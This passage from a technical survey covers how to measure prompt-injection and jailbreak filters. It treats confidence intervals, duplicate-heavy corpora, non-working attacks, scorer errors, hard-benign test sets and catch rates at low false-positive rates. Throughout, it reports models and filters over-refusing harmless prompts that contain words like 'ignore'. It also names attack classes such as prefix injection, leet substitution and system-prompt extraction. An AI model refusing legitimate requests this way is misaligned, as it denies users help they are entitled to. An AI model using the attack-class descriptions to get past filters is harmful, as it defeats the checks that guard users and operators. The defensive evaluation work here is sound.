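Here $c_i$ is the catch rate for family $i$, and $w_i$ is that family's expected share of attacks. With equal numbers of the two types, these rules would catch about 65% of attacks. If 90% of attacks were the quieter type, the rules would catch about 43%.

### Near-copies and the margin of error

Suppose a filter catches 95 of 100 attacks. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying catch rates that fit this result reasonably well:

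$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.95$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the range is about 89% to 98%. The formula also gives sensible ranges when the measured catch rate is near 0% or 100%. For a filter that catches 30 attacks out of 30, the range is 89% to 100%, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give a margin of error of zero.

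The Wilson interval assumes that the prompts are independent. Prompts from one template usually are not, because a filter that recognises the template's wording will probably catch all of them. Statisticians measure this with a correlation $r$. It is 0 if the result for one prompt carries no information about the others from the same template, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With $m$ prompts per template, the design effect is

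$$D = 1 + (m-1)r,$$

and dividing the number of prompts by $D$ gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. For 300 prompts from 10 templates with a correlation of 0.5, $D$ is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 300 prompts are worth about 19 independent ones. If the filter caught 285 of them, the naive interval would be 92% to 97%. With 19 effective prompts, it is roughly 76% to 99%.

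Generating more prompts from the same 10 templates barely raises the effective number. Going from 300 prompts to 3,000 raises it only from 19.4 to 19.9, and with 10 templates it can never exceed 20. Spreading the original 300 prompts over 20 templates would raise it to 37.5.

Munirathinam's synthetic benchmark combines six types of document, such as a team email and a financial report, with five styles of payload to make 30 attacks. The baseline keyword rules caught 24 of them. If the 30 results were independent, the Wilson interval would be 63% to 90%. But Munirathinam links all six misses to a single payload structure. Since there are six document types, the rules seem to have missed one payload style in every type of document and caught the other four styles each time. In that case the test has five independent results rather than 30, and the interval for four out of five is 38% to 96%.

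Adding either of two new checks raised the score to 30 out of 30. Munirathinam acknowledges knowing what these checks measure when designing the benchmark, and later built another set of 30 attacks with reworded payloads. The keyword rules and both new checks together caught 22 of these (73%), but the rate varied widely by family. They caught every attack in three of the five families, half of the attempts to override instructions, and one in six of the attempts to extract the system prompt.

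Testers don't always know which prompts share a template, particularly when they combine several collections. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used software to sort near-copies (prompts whose overlap in small pieces of text was at least 80%) into "lineage groups". Their 25,000 prompts formed 21,807 groups. They then repeated their comparisons with the group as the unit.

This changed one conclusion. Without its store of known attack patterns, the gateway missed 258 attacks it had previously caught and stopped wrongly flagging 206 harmless prompts. Counting by prompt gave a probability of 0.018 that a split this uneven would arise by chance if the two versions were equally accurate. Counting by lineage group gave 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. All the other conclusions held.

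Grouping prompts by shared text finds only some of the prompts in each seed family. A Base64 copy of a prompt has almost no text in common with the original, so the two would be put in different groups. A tester who generates the prompts can record the template and original prompt for each one, which is more reliable than reconstructing families afterwards. With those records, the tester can repeatedly draw whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculate the catch rate each time to see how much it varies.

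A correct confidence interval still applies only to prompts like those in the corpus. The gateway's catch rate of 80.7% has a Wilson interval of 80.0% to 81.4%. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran the gateway on 900 attacks from public collections that were not in the corpus, it caught 31.2% of them.

### Attacks that do not work

A generator can produce text that resembles an attack but would not work on any model. Gakh's figures suggest this can be common. Of 320 plain requests, only 170 still worked after Gakh added prefix injection, and only 60 after leet letter substitution. Replacing too many letters made the prompts unreadable to the model, so Gakh changed at most two characters per word.

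Without this check, the leet class would have had 320 prompts, 260 of them duds. LLM Guard caught 36 of the 60 that worked, or 60%. With the duds included, its catch rate would have been 89% if it had also caught 250 of them, but 19% if it had caught only 26. Including duds can raise or lower a catch rate, depending on whether they keep the features that the filter detects.

Whether an attack works also depends on the model and the number of tries. All 11,000 attacks in the 2025 corpus had worked on GPT-3.5. When Gakh and Bahsi ran them on two stronger models, about 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mix of successful attacks also changed. Prefix injection was the most successful technique on GPT-4o, while combinations of several techniques mostly failed. A catch rate for attacks that work on GPT-4o would therefore weight the classes very differently.

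Attacks that fail against the model may still be worth keeping in the corpus. The operator may want to know that someone is trying to attack the application, and a prompt that fails on this model may work on the next one. But a filter shouldn't get credit for preventing harm when it blocks a prompt that wouldn't have worked. The tester can run each attack several times on a named model with the filter off, mark the ones that work, and report the catch rate both for the whole corpus and for the marked attacks. Munirathinam's garak test could not separate working attacks from failed ones, because the prompts came from a scan of garak's dummy target and no model had responded to them.

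### Errors by the scorer

Deciding which attacks work requires a scorer, and scorers make mistakes. Gakh's scorer compared each response with the system prompt and counted a leak if their similarity was at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would miss a system prompt that the model had translated or encoded. It might also count a harmless answer as a leak, since the system prompt mostly listed what the assistant could do, and a user might ask what it can do.

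The canary words in Vigil and Rebuff were far worse at recognising leaks. When Gakh and Bahsi tested them on attacks known to work, Vigil's detected none of the leaks and Rebuff's detected at most 1% in any class. The model had revealed its instructions but left out the random string, apparently because it did not treat the string as part of them. A tester who used either canary word as the scorer would have concluded that the application was almost perfectly safe. After Gakh and Bahsi instructed the model when to include the string, Rebuff's check detected 41% to 94% of the attacks, depending on the class.

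Less dramatic errors matter too, especially when few attacks succeed. If $p$ is the true attack success rate, $s$ the share of successes that the scorer recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, the measured rate is

$$q = ps + (1-p)f.$$

In the earlier example of 200 attacks, a filter reduced the attack success rate from 15% to 2%. A scorer with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ would report 17.8% without the filter and 6.7% with it, assuming the scorer has the same error rates on the filter's block messages. The filter prevented 87% of the successful attacks, but it would appear to have prevented only 62%.

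To correct for this, people can label a random sample of responses by hand, use the labels to estimate $s$ and $f$, and calculate

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

When $q$ is close to $f$, a small error in $f$ changes the corrected rate a lot. Estimating $f$ from the sample as 4% instead of 5% would give a corrected rate of 3.1% instead of 2%. It is better to identify block messages from the filter's log and exclude them from scoring.

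Testing a filter alone avoids the problem of judging responses, but the test depends on the labels in the corpus. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş warn that some of their labels reflect the form of a prompt rather than its harm. If 5 of every 100 "attacks" in a corpus are harmless, a perfect filter would appear to catch only 95%.

### Filter decisions and model outcomes

A filter's catch rate and a model's attack success rate are not enough to determine how many attacks would succeed against the model behind the filter. Vigil missed 16.2% of the attacks in the 2025 corpus, and about 2% of the corpus worked on GPT-4o. If Vigil is equally likely to miss the attacks that work and those that fail, multiplying these rates gives the share that would succeed against GPT-4o behind Vigil, about 0.3%, or 36 out of 11,000. Without that assumption, the published totals are consistent with a wide range of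 results.

| | GPT-4o obeyed | GPT-4o did not obey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil flagged | 0 to 220 | 8,998 to 9,218 | 9,218 |
| Vigil passed | 0 to 220 | 1,562 to 1,782 | 1,782 |
| Total | about 220 | about 10,780 | 11,000 |

Vigil might have stopped anywhere from none to all of the 220 attacks that worked. Of the about 2,090 attacks that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between 0 and 1,782 could have got past Vigil. Only a log of whether Vigil caught each prompt and whether that prompt worked on the model can narrow these ranges. Every attack in the corpus had worked on GPT-3.5, however, so all 1,782 that Vigil missed would be expected to succeed there, an attack success rate of 16.2%.

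Rebuff complicates this further because its catch rate depends partly on the model. Its canary check looks for the random string in the response, so it can fire only after the model has revealed that string. If GPT-4o refuses an attack, the string does not appear and the check does not fire. An operator who replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o could therefore see Rebuff's catch rate fall even though the application had become safer.

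## Benign prompts that filters block (from 2024)

A test that contains only attacks, such as promptmap's firewall test, gives a perfect score to a filter that flags everything. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares dozens of filters, including one injection filter that flagged every benign prompt and another that flagged 77.6% of them.

In *InjecGuard* (October 2024), Li and Liu tested nine filters on attacks, on benign prompts from two existing benchmarks, and on NotInject, their new set of 339 benign prompts containing words typical of attacks. The table gives the results in percent for eight of the filters. Fmops, Deepset and ProtectAI v2 are small classifiers named after their developers, Lakera Guard is a commercial product, and InjecGuard is Li and Liu's classifier. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 are larger models that Li and Liu asked to judge each text.

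| Filter | Attacks caught | Other benign prompts blocked | NotInject prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 97.1 | 73.2 | 99.1 |
| Fmops | 93.5 | 65.4 | 94.4 |
| Deepset | 91.5 | 65.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 9.2 | 13.3 |
| InjecGuard | 77.4 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6 | 13.8 | 43.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

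The three filters with the highest catch rates also blocked about two-thirds or more of the benign prompts outside NotInject, so any reasonable benign set would have shown that they block too much. NotInject was more useful for testing ProtectAI v2, which blocked 13.8% of the other benign prompts but 43.4% of those with trigger words.

A benign-only set has the opposite weakness, because a filter that never flags anything gets a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 blocked one NotInject prompt but missed more than 70% of the attacks. Li and Liu describe ProtectAI v2's result on NotInject as close to random guessing, since a coin toss would block half the prompts. That comparison means little without the filter's catch rate.

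### How Li and Liu made NotInject

Benign prompts that resemble attacks in words or form are known as hard-benign prompts. To write some, Li and Liu first needed a list of words that are common in attacks and uncommon elsewhere. They ranked the words in a collection of attacks by frequency, did the same for a collection of benign prompts, and calculated the difference for each word $w$:

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

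Here $R_b$ is the word's rank among benign prompts and $R_m$ is its rank among attacks, where rank 1 is the most frequent word. A word that ranks 3,000th in benign prompts and 40th in attacks has a difference of 2,960, which makes it a strong candidate.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed candidates that it did not associate with attacks. Three people with security expertise scored the remaining words from 1 to 5 for how often they appear in attacks, and Li and Liu kept those that averaged above 3. GPT-4o-mini used the resulting 113 trigger words to write 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model checked the sentences for anything that could work as an injection, and people reviewed them all.

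Filters generally blocked prompts with more trigger words more often. ProtectAI v2 blocked 23.9% of the prompts with one trigger word, 52.2% with two and 54.0% with three. GPT-4o blocked 4.4%, 14.2% and 21.2%. The first version of Prompt Guard let through only three prompts, each with one trigger word.

The number of words may not be the only reason, because the topics also change. Everyday questions fall from 58 of the one-word prompts to 19 of the three-word prompts, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. A filter that tends to block technical language would therefore also block more of the three-word prompts.

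### Trigger words as a shortcut

Li and Liu attribute these false positives to a shortcut that filters learn. If "ignore" appears mostly in attacks in the training data, a classifier can get most of the labels right by reacting to that word, without learning what an attack is. In their example, a programmer asks whether a warning in some code can be ignored. ProtectAI v2 flagged the question, and most of its attention weight (a measure of how strongly a model draws on each word) was on "ignore".

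Attention plots are weak evidence because, as Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reconstructed*, they show where a model attends, not which words change its classification. Li and Liu also ran a more direct test on their own classifier, giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't contain an injection, so any token the classifier flagged had to be a shortcut.

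They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign sentences around the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and trained the classifier again from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts it blocked fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Since the new sentences were the only change, these results are good evidence that the classifier had relied on trigger words.

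This result is weaker evidence that the added training reduces false blocks in general, because the new training sentences came from the same model as NotInject, with the same instructions and the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. On the hard-benign prompts in Lakera's PINT test set, the share blocked fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%. Adding more sentences reduced false blocks on NotInject but also let more attacks through. With 500 sentences, the classifier blocked 25.4% of NotInject and caught 80.6% of attacks, while with 2,000 it blocked 7.4% and caught 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the test sets, so their published scores are probably slightly inflated.

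Changes meant to catch more attacks can also make a filter block more benign prompts. Before adding the benign sentences, Li and Liu had added 435 attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets. The catch rate rose by almost six percentage points, but the share of NotInject prompts blocked rose by eleven. Munirathinam added two checks to prompt-shield that raised its score on the synthetic attacks to 30 out of 30, but one of them also raised its false positives on NotInject from 3 to 13. That check looks for verbs like "show" near nouns like "instructions", so it flagged a request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

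A shortcut can also depend on more than a single word. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested language models trained to resist injections, which can learn the same kind of shortcut as filters. It used 61 benign texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass", some in everyday contexts and some about security. Models trained with the StruQ method refused about 70% of both kinds. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3.3% to 6.7% of the everyday texts but 45% to 65% of the security ones, apparently because they had learned to react to trigger words mainly when the subject was security. A test set of only everyday sentences would have missed most of the SecAlign models' refusals.

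### NotInject in September 2026

The 2024 scores are now out of date. For example, Meta has since replaced the first version of Prompt Guard. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published NotInject results for eight guard models that were newer or still current, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. The figures are the percentages of benign prompts that each model blocked.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
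|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77 | 5.31 | 10.62 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0.88 | 3.54 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.65 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each prompt accounts for 0.88 percentage points. Granite Guardian's rise from 2 blocked prompts to 12 is probably real, since the 95% Wilson intervals are about 0.5% to 6% and about 6% to 18%. The other seven filters differ from one another by four prompts or fewer in each column, which could easily be chance.

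The models in this table screen for harmful content such as violence or hate speech, and Lek and colleagues do not report how many injections they catch, so the results do not show two years of progress over the first table. Llama Guard 3 blocked one prompt out of 339 in both tables, but in 2024 it also caught only 28% of the attacks. A model that detects few injections is unlikely to block a prompt for containing the word "ignore".

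Content-safety models have their own trigger words. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard blocked 23.0% of these and LLaDA-Guard blocked 12.1%, although LLaDA-Guard had blocked nothing in NotInject. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses a similar set called XSTest, which includes a prompt asking how not to "bomb" a school test, and reports a false-positive rate of 4.0% for its own guard. Which benign prompts are hard for a filter depends on what it has learned to detect, so a tester needs hard benign prompts that match the filter's purpose.

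### Public and written prompts in PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim created PIDS-Bench to test how filters treat benign prompts not built around a list of trigger words. The benchmark has 1,472 hard-benign prompts in two groups.

The first group contains 872 prompts from public collections. Of these, 664 come from LMSYS-Chat-1M (real conversations with chatbots), 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly-15K. Shire and Kim kept prompts that touched on subjects such as security, system prompts or how models behave. They chose the prompts without checking whether any filter blocked them, since selecting prompts that filters had already flagged would have predetermined the result.

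The other 600 prompts were written for the benchmark, with 75 in each of eight families, including security education, attack analysis, technical documentation and fiction. Each had to look like an injection but contain no attempt to change the model's behaviour or obtain protected content.

Shire and Kim trained three classifiers on 27,093 other prompts, about half of them attacks. The classifiers were DeBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, both neural models from the BERT family, and a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs. They trained each classifier five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The table shows F1 and the percentages of benign prompts blocked at a threshold of 0.5. "Ordinary" means the benign prompts in the regular test set, which came from the same sources as the training data.

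| Classifier | F1 on the regular test set | Ordinary prompts blocked | Public hard-benign prompts blocked | Written hard-benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2 | 31.4 | 48.1 |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| Word counts | 0.966 | 5.1 | 46.2 | 33.2 |

DeBERTa had the highest F1, but it blocked nearly a third of the public prompts. Across its five training runs, the standard deviation was only 0.0008 for F1, but for the share of prompts blocked it was 5.3 percentage points on the public prompts and 8.6 on the written ones. Two copies of a filter with practically the same F1 can therefore block quite different shares of benign prompts, and a test of a single training run would not reveal this.

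Shire and Kim also tested four ready-made filters at their default settings.

| Filter | Attacks caught (%) | Public prompts blocked (%) | Written prompts blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8 | 8.3 | 41.0 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4 | 82.5 | 77.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0 | 23.7 | 9.7 |

They suggest that training specifically on injections makes filters block so many benign prompts. Their evidence is that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which they class as general safety filters, blocked fewer than the classifiers they had trained. ProtectAI v2, an injection filter, doesn't fit this pattern. It caught more than twice as many attacks as Prompt Guard 2 but blocked no more of the public prompts.

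The evidence is better on which features trigger the filters. A simple list of keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the regular test set but flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign prompts. Words that raised the word-count classifier's attack score included "disregard", "system" and "hidden". The classifier gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist role hijacking, so it would have blocked someone trying to prevent attacks.

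A prompt's form also affected whether it was blocked. DeBERTa blocked 59.1% of public prompts with instruction-like phrasing, such as a request to act as some character, and 24.7% of the rest. The collection a prompt came from had a smaller, separate effect. Shire and Kim present shortcut learning in the neural classifiers as a hypothesis, because nobody can read those models' weights the way one can read a list of words.

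### Mislabelled attacks in a benign set

Wrong labels can distort a filter's false-positive rate as well as its catch rate. Some role-play requests from real users may be jailbreak attempts mislabeled as benign, because some people try jailbreaks on public chatbots.

Shire and Kim checked a sample of 200 hard-benign prompts. The first author judged 197 benign and the other three not clearly benign. A second annotator then labelled all 200 without seeing the first labels or any filter's verdicts. The two agreed on 199. They disagreed on a refusal message from a content-moderation system, which could reasonably be given either label.

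Agreement on 199 out of 200 sounds close to perfect, but two people who call nearly everything benign will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 97%. Kappa was still very high, at 0.85. The annotators agreed much less on whether a benign prompt was about security (a kappa of 0.53). That judgement does not affect the false-positive rate, but it shows how unclear the category's boundaries are. Both annotators belonged to the project, and Shire and Kim say an outside audit is still needed.

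They take the single disagreement as a label-error rate of 0.5%. The three doubtful prompts seem a better guide, since two people can agree that a label is wrong, and they give a rate of 1.5%. To see how much this could matter, let $m$ be the share of the benign set that consists of mislabelled attacks, $f$ the filter's true false-positive rate, and $c$ its catch rate on those attacks. The measured false-positive rate is

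$$f_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)f + mc,$$

which differs from the true rate by $m(c-f)$. Normally a filter catches attacks more often than it flags benign prompts, so mislabelled attacks make it look worse than it is. Shire and Kim go further and argue that they can never make it look better. That holds for the number of false positives but not quite for the rate. If the filter missed most of the mislabelled attacks, they would count as benign prompts that passed correctly and would lower the rate a little.

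The effect on DeBERTa is small. If 1.5% of the public prompts were really attacks, its true rate would be between 30.4% (if it blocked all of them) and 31.9% (if it blocked none), compared with the measured 31.4%.

The same errors distort the measured rate far more when false positives are rare. If mislabelled attacks made up 1.5% of the benign set, a filter with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% that caught 90% of them would have a measured rate of 1.8%, more than three times the true rate. A second filter with the same true rate that caught only half of those attacks would have a measured rate of 1.2% and look better despite being worse. For a filter with few false positives, it makes sense to have people read every flagged prompt in the benign set before publishing the rate.

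### The threshold sweep

To test whether 0.5 was the wrong threshold, Shire and Kim varied it from 0 to 1 for every classifier and every training run. They looked for a setting that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and blocked no more than 10% of the public prompts.

Shire and Kim found no threshold that met the F1 requirement while blocking 10% or less of public prompts, a limit they consider lenient and too high for many applications. Among the thresholds that met the requirement, the lowest share of public prompts blocked averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-count classifier. The lowest share in any single run was 12.3%, with DistilBERT.

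In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of the hard-benign prompts scored 0.1 or lower and 32.1% scored 0.9 or higher. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore change the filter's decision on only about 5% of them. A threshold above 0.9 would block fewer benign prompts but let more attacks through.

Correcting the classifiers' overconfidence did not help either. Shire and Kim used temperature scaling, which makes extreme scores less extreme. The scores became better estimates of probability, but the ranking of prompts did not change, so a benign prompt that had ranked above many attacks still did.

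The result depends partly on the F1 requirement. Even a filter with no false positives in the regular test set must catch about 90.5% of attacks to reach an F1 of 0.95. An operator who accepts a lower F1 can block fewer benign prompts. With a threshold chosen using the hard-benign labels, DistilBERT could block as little as 5% of the two groups combined while catching 78.9% of attacks.

The sweep's conclusion also applies only to the three classifiers trained on PIDS-Bench data. ProtectAI v2 meets the 10% limit at its default threshold, but its F1 of 0.904 misses the F1 requirement. The comparison is uneven, however, because only the other classifiers had trained on prompts like those in the regular test set.

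### Benign examples added to the training data

More training might separate these prompts from attacks if a threshold can't. Shire and Kim added 419 hard-benign prompts to the training data and retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT five times each. The added prompts resembled the written test group, but none appeared in it. The figures are the percentages of prompts blocked.

| Classifier | Public, before | Public, after | Written, before | Written, after |
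|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 31.4 | 31.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| DistilBERT | 46.1 | 39.0 | 48.4 | 1.2 |

False positives nearly disappeared on the written prompts. On the public prompts, DeBERTa hardly changed, and DistilBERT improved, but with only five runs the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). F1 stayed the same on the regular test set but fell by one to three points on medical, legal, financial and programming text.

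A developer who tested only on the written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Pooling the two groups would also have been misleading, because DeBERTa's combined rate fell from 38.3% to 18.4%, as if the rate had halved for both groups.

The classifiers most likely learned to recognise the style of the written prompts, and real users don't write in that style. Li and Liu's classifier had likewise improved much more on NotInject, which was made the same way as its new training sentences, than on the PINT prompts. The number of examples doesn't seem to be the problem, because Shire and Kim found no clear trend on the public prompts when they added 100, 200, 300 or 419. They did not try training on benign prompts from public collections, which is the obvious next experiment and could well work better.

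### Ordinary prompts, hard-benign prompts and real traffic

Li and Liu tested ProtectAI v2, and so did Shire and Kim. It blocked 2.8% of the benign texts in PINT, 8.3% of the public prompts in PIDS-Bench, 24.8% of the benign prompts in the content-safety benchmark WildGuard, 41.0% of the written prompts in PIDS-Bench and 43.4% of NotInject. The filter's false-positive rate depends on the benign set, so a published rate means little unless the set is named with it.

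Ordinary prompts show whether a filter is usable. A filter that blocks two-thirds of them, as some from 2024 did, can be rejected without further testing. Passing is less informative. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that filters tested only on attacks and ordinary benign text may look strong while blocking realistic prompts. Results on ordinary text also vary by subject. Shire and Kim's word-count classifier flagged none of 250 medical texts but 25.2% of 250 legal ones, which came from European Court of Human Rights material and had not been selected to resemble attacks.

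Hard-benign prompts show which mistakes a filter makes and can show whether a new version has fixed them. They don't always produce high false-positive rates. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard blocked 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts (2.2%) from OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke needless refusals.

The main objection to such sets is that they exaggerate the harm. Few people ask a chatbot about prompt injection, so a benchmark full of such questions makes a filter look much worse than its users would find it. Shire and Kim largely accept this, writing that their rates do not estimate what would happen in deployment and that the written group is a deliberate worst case. They argue that developers still need to know about the weakness, which F1 conceals, and that some applications, such as security courses and support tools for programmers, receive these questions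 all the time. Li and Liu have the opposite concern, that NotInject may understate the problem in specialised fields such as medicine and finance.

Only real traffic can settle how often a particular application blocks its users, and neither team tested any. Traffic arrives without labels, so somebody has to separate the benign prompts from the attacks, and when false positives are rare it takes a very large sample to measure them. But an operator can make a rough estimate from a small sample of traffic. If $a$ is the share of benign prompts that resemble the hard-benign set, $h$ the filter's false-positive rate on that set and $o$ its rate on everything else, the overall rate is

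$$F = ah + (1-a)o.$$

DeBERTa blocked 31.4% of the public prompts and 1.2% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, an application where 1% of benign prompts concern security would block about 1.5% of its benign prompts. If 20% concerned security, as might happen in a security course, it would block about 7.3%. Both estimates are probably too low, because the ordinary prompts came from the same sources as DeBERTa's training data, and an application's users will write about other things in other ways.

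## Catch rate at a fixed low false-positive rate (from 2025)

Even a 1% false-positive rate can be far too high for an application with heavy traffic, because nearly all of that traffic is harmless. Most of the filters in the 2024 tests had much higher rates. Since 2025, several research teams have therefore fixed the false-positive rate first, usually at 1% or less, and then compared filters by the share of attacks they catch.

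### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 950 of the attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign requests, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 alarms are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $R$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms (the precision) is

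$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When attacks are rare, a better catch rate barely changes the share of flagged requests that are attacks. Catching all 1,000 attacks would raise it from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would leave 999 false alarms and raise the share to about 49%. If only one request in 100,000 were an attack, less than 1% of the requests flagged at that lower rate would be attacks.

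In 1999, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the same argument to intrusion detection systems, which monitor computer networks for break-ins. He concluded that false alarms set the limit on how useful such a system can be. Overlooking how rare attacks are when judging an alarm is an example of what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Test corpora make this mistake more likely. On a corpus with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, the filter with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99%.

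How much the low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews every alarm, a precision of 8.7% means they read more than ten harmless requests for each attack. If the filter blocks automatically, it turns away 9,990 harmless requests while stopping 950 attacks.

### PromptShield

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, built a test of prompt-injection filters around this problem. They point out that an application's developer can run a filter on that application's requests, or a model provider can run one on everything, including ordinary chats. They treat the chats as benign because users have little reason to inject instructions against themselves and there is no application prompt to override. A provider handles so many chats that even a small false-positive rate would affect a lot of people.

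Their benchmark, also called PromptShield, has separate training and test data. The benign training prompts include conversations from UltraChat, and the benign test prompts include programming tasks and conversations from LMSYS. Jacob and colleagues used 20,000 of the training prompts to fine-tune several models as filters. They ran these and five existing filters on about 24,000 test prompts, adjusting each filter's threshold to reach each of four false-positive rates. The table gives catch rates in percent for six of the filters.

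| Filter | AUC | At 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8 | 87.8 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa, 184 million) | 0.976 | 43.2 | 40.5 | 31.5 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
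| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

AUC is a poor guide to these catch rates. Prompt Guard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better wherever false positives are low, but Prompt Guard catches more attacks at 0.1%. Two filters can change rank more than once along their ROC curves, so a tester should compare them at the false-positive rate the operator intends to use.

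The DeBERTa version's catch rate is zero at a 0.05% false-positive rate because Jacob and colleagues found no threshold below the maximum score that would bring its false positives down that far. Presumably too many benign prompts scored at or very near the maximum. The zero therefore does not mean that the model recognises no attacks.

With one attack per 1,000 requests, the best filter would produce these alarms per million requests:

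| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Benign requests flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

Moving from the first row to the last removes about 9,500 false alarms and lets through another 473 attacks.

The comparison favours PromptShield over the older filters because its training and test data contain attacks built with the same four techniques, though the source texts and linking phrases differ. The older filters had not trained on this data. Size also plays a part, since the Llama model is more than 25 times as large as any other filter in the table. But the DeBERTa version of PromptShield caught 31.5% of attacks at 0.1% false positives, against 6.6% for InjecGuard, which uses the same underlying model, so size can't explain the whole gap. Familiarity with the attack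 techniques might explain much of the rest.

The Prompt Guard figures also need caution, because Jacob and colleagues counted only the first version's "jailbreak" label and ignored its "injection" label. They did this because the filter labelled harmless text such as "hello!" an injection, and its developers told them that the jailbreak label was closer to what they were testing. Counted this way, the filter flagged 2.9% of benign prompts at the default threshold of 0.5. Li and Liu had found 73.2% on their own benign prompts, and the choice of label probably accounts for most of the difference.

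### Meta's figures for Prompt Guard 2

Meta adopted the same kind of measurement for the second version of its filter. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports catch rates at a 1% false-positive rate on a private set of English jailbreaks and benign prompts, drawn from different sources than the filter's training data.

| Filter | AUC | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives |
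|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.980 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The 86M model's catch rate was more than four times that of the first version, but its AUC was slightly lower, so a developer who compared only AUCs would have kept the old filter.

Part of the improvement comes from a narrower task. The first version also tried to detect injected instructions that did not use jailbreak techniques. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this caused too many false positives, because the filter had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. They restricted the new version to detecting explicit jailbreak techniques, used more varied training data and changed the training objective to reduce false positives on unfamiliar text. The private test set contains the kind of attack that the new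 version targets, so the 97.5% result is weak evidence of how well the filter catches injections without explicit jailbreak techniques.

Nobody outside Meta can repeat the test, and readers can't calculate a margin of error because Chennabasappa and colleagues do not give the number of prompts. They left out competing filters because they had chosen the data to be unfamiliar to Prompt Guard in particular. A separate test on agents does include competitors. For that test, they set each filter's threshold at the point where false positives reduced the agent's task performance by 3%.

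### Setting the threshold before the test

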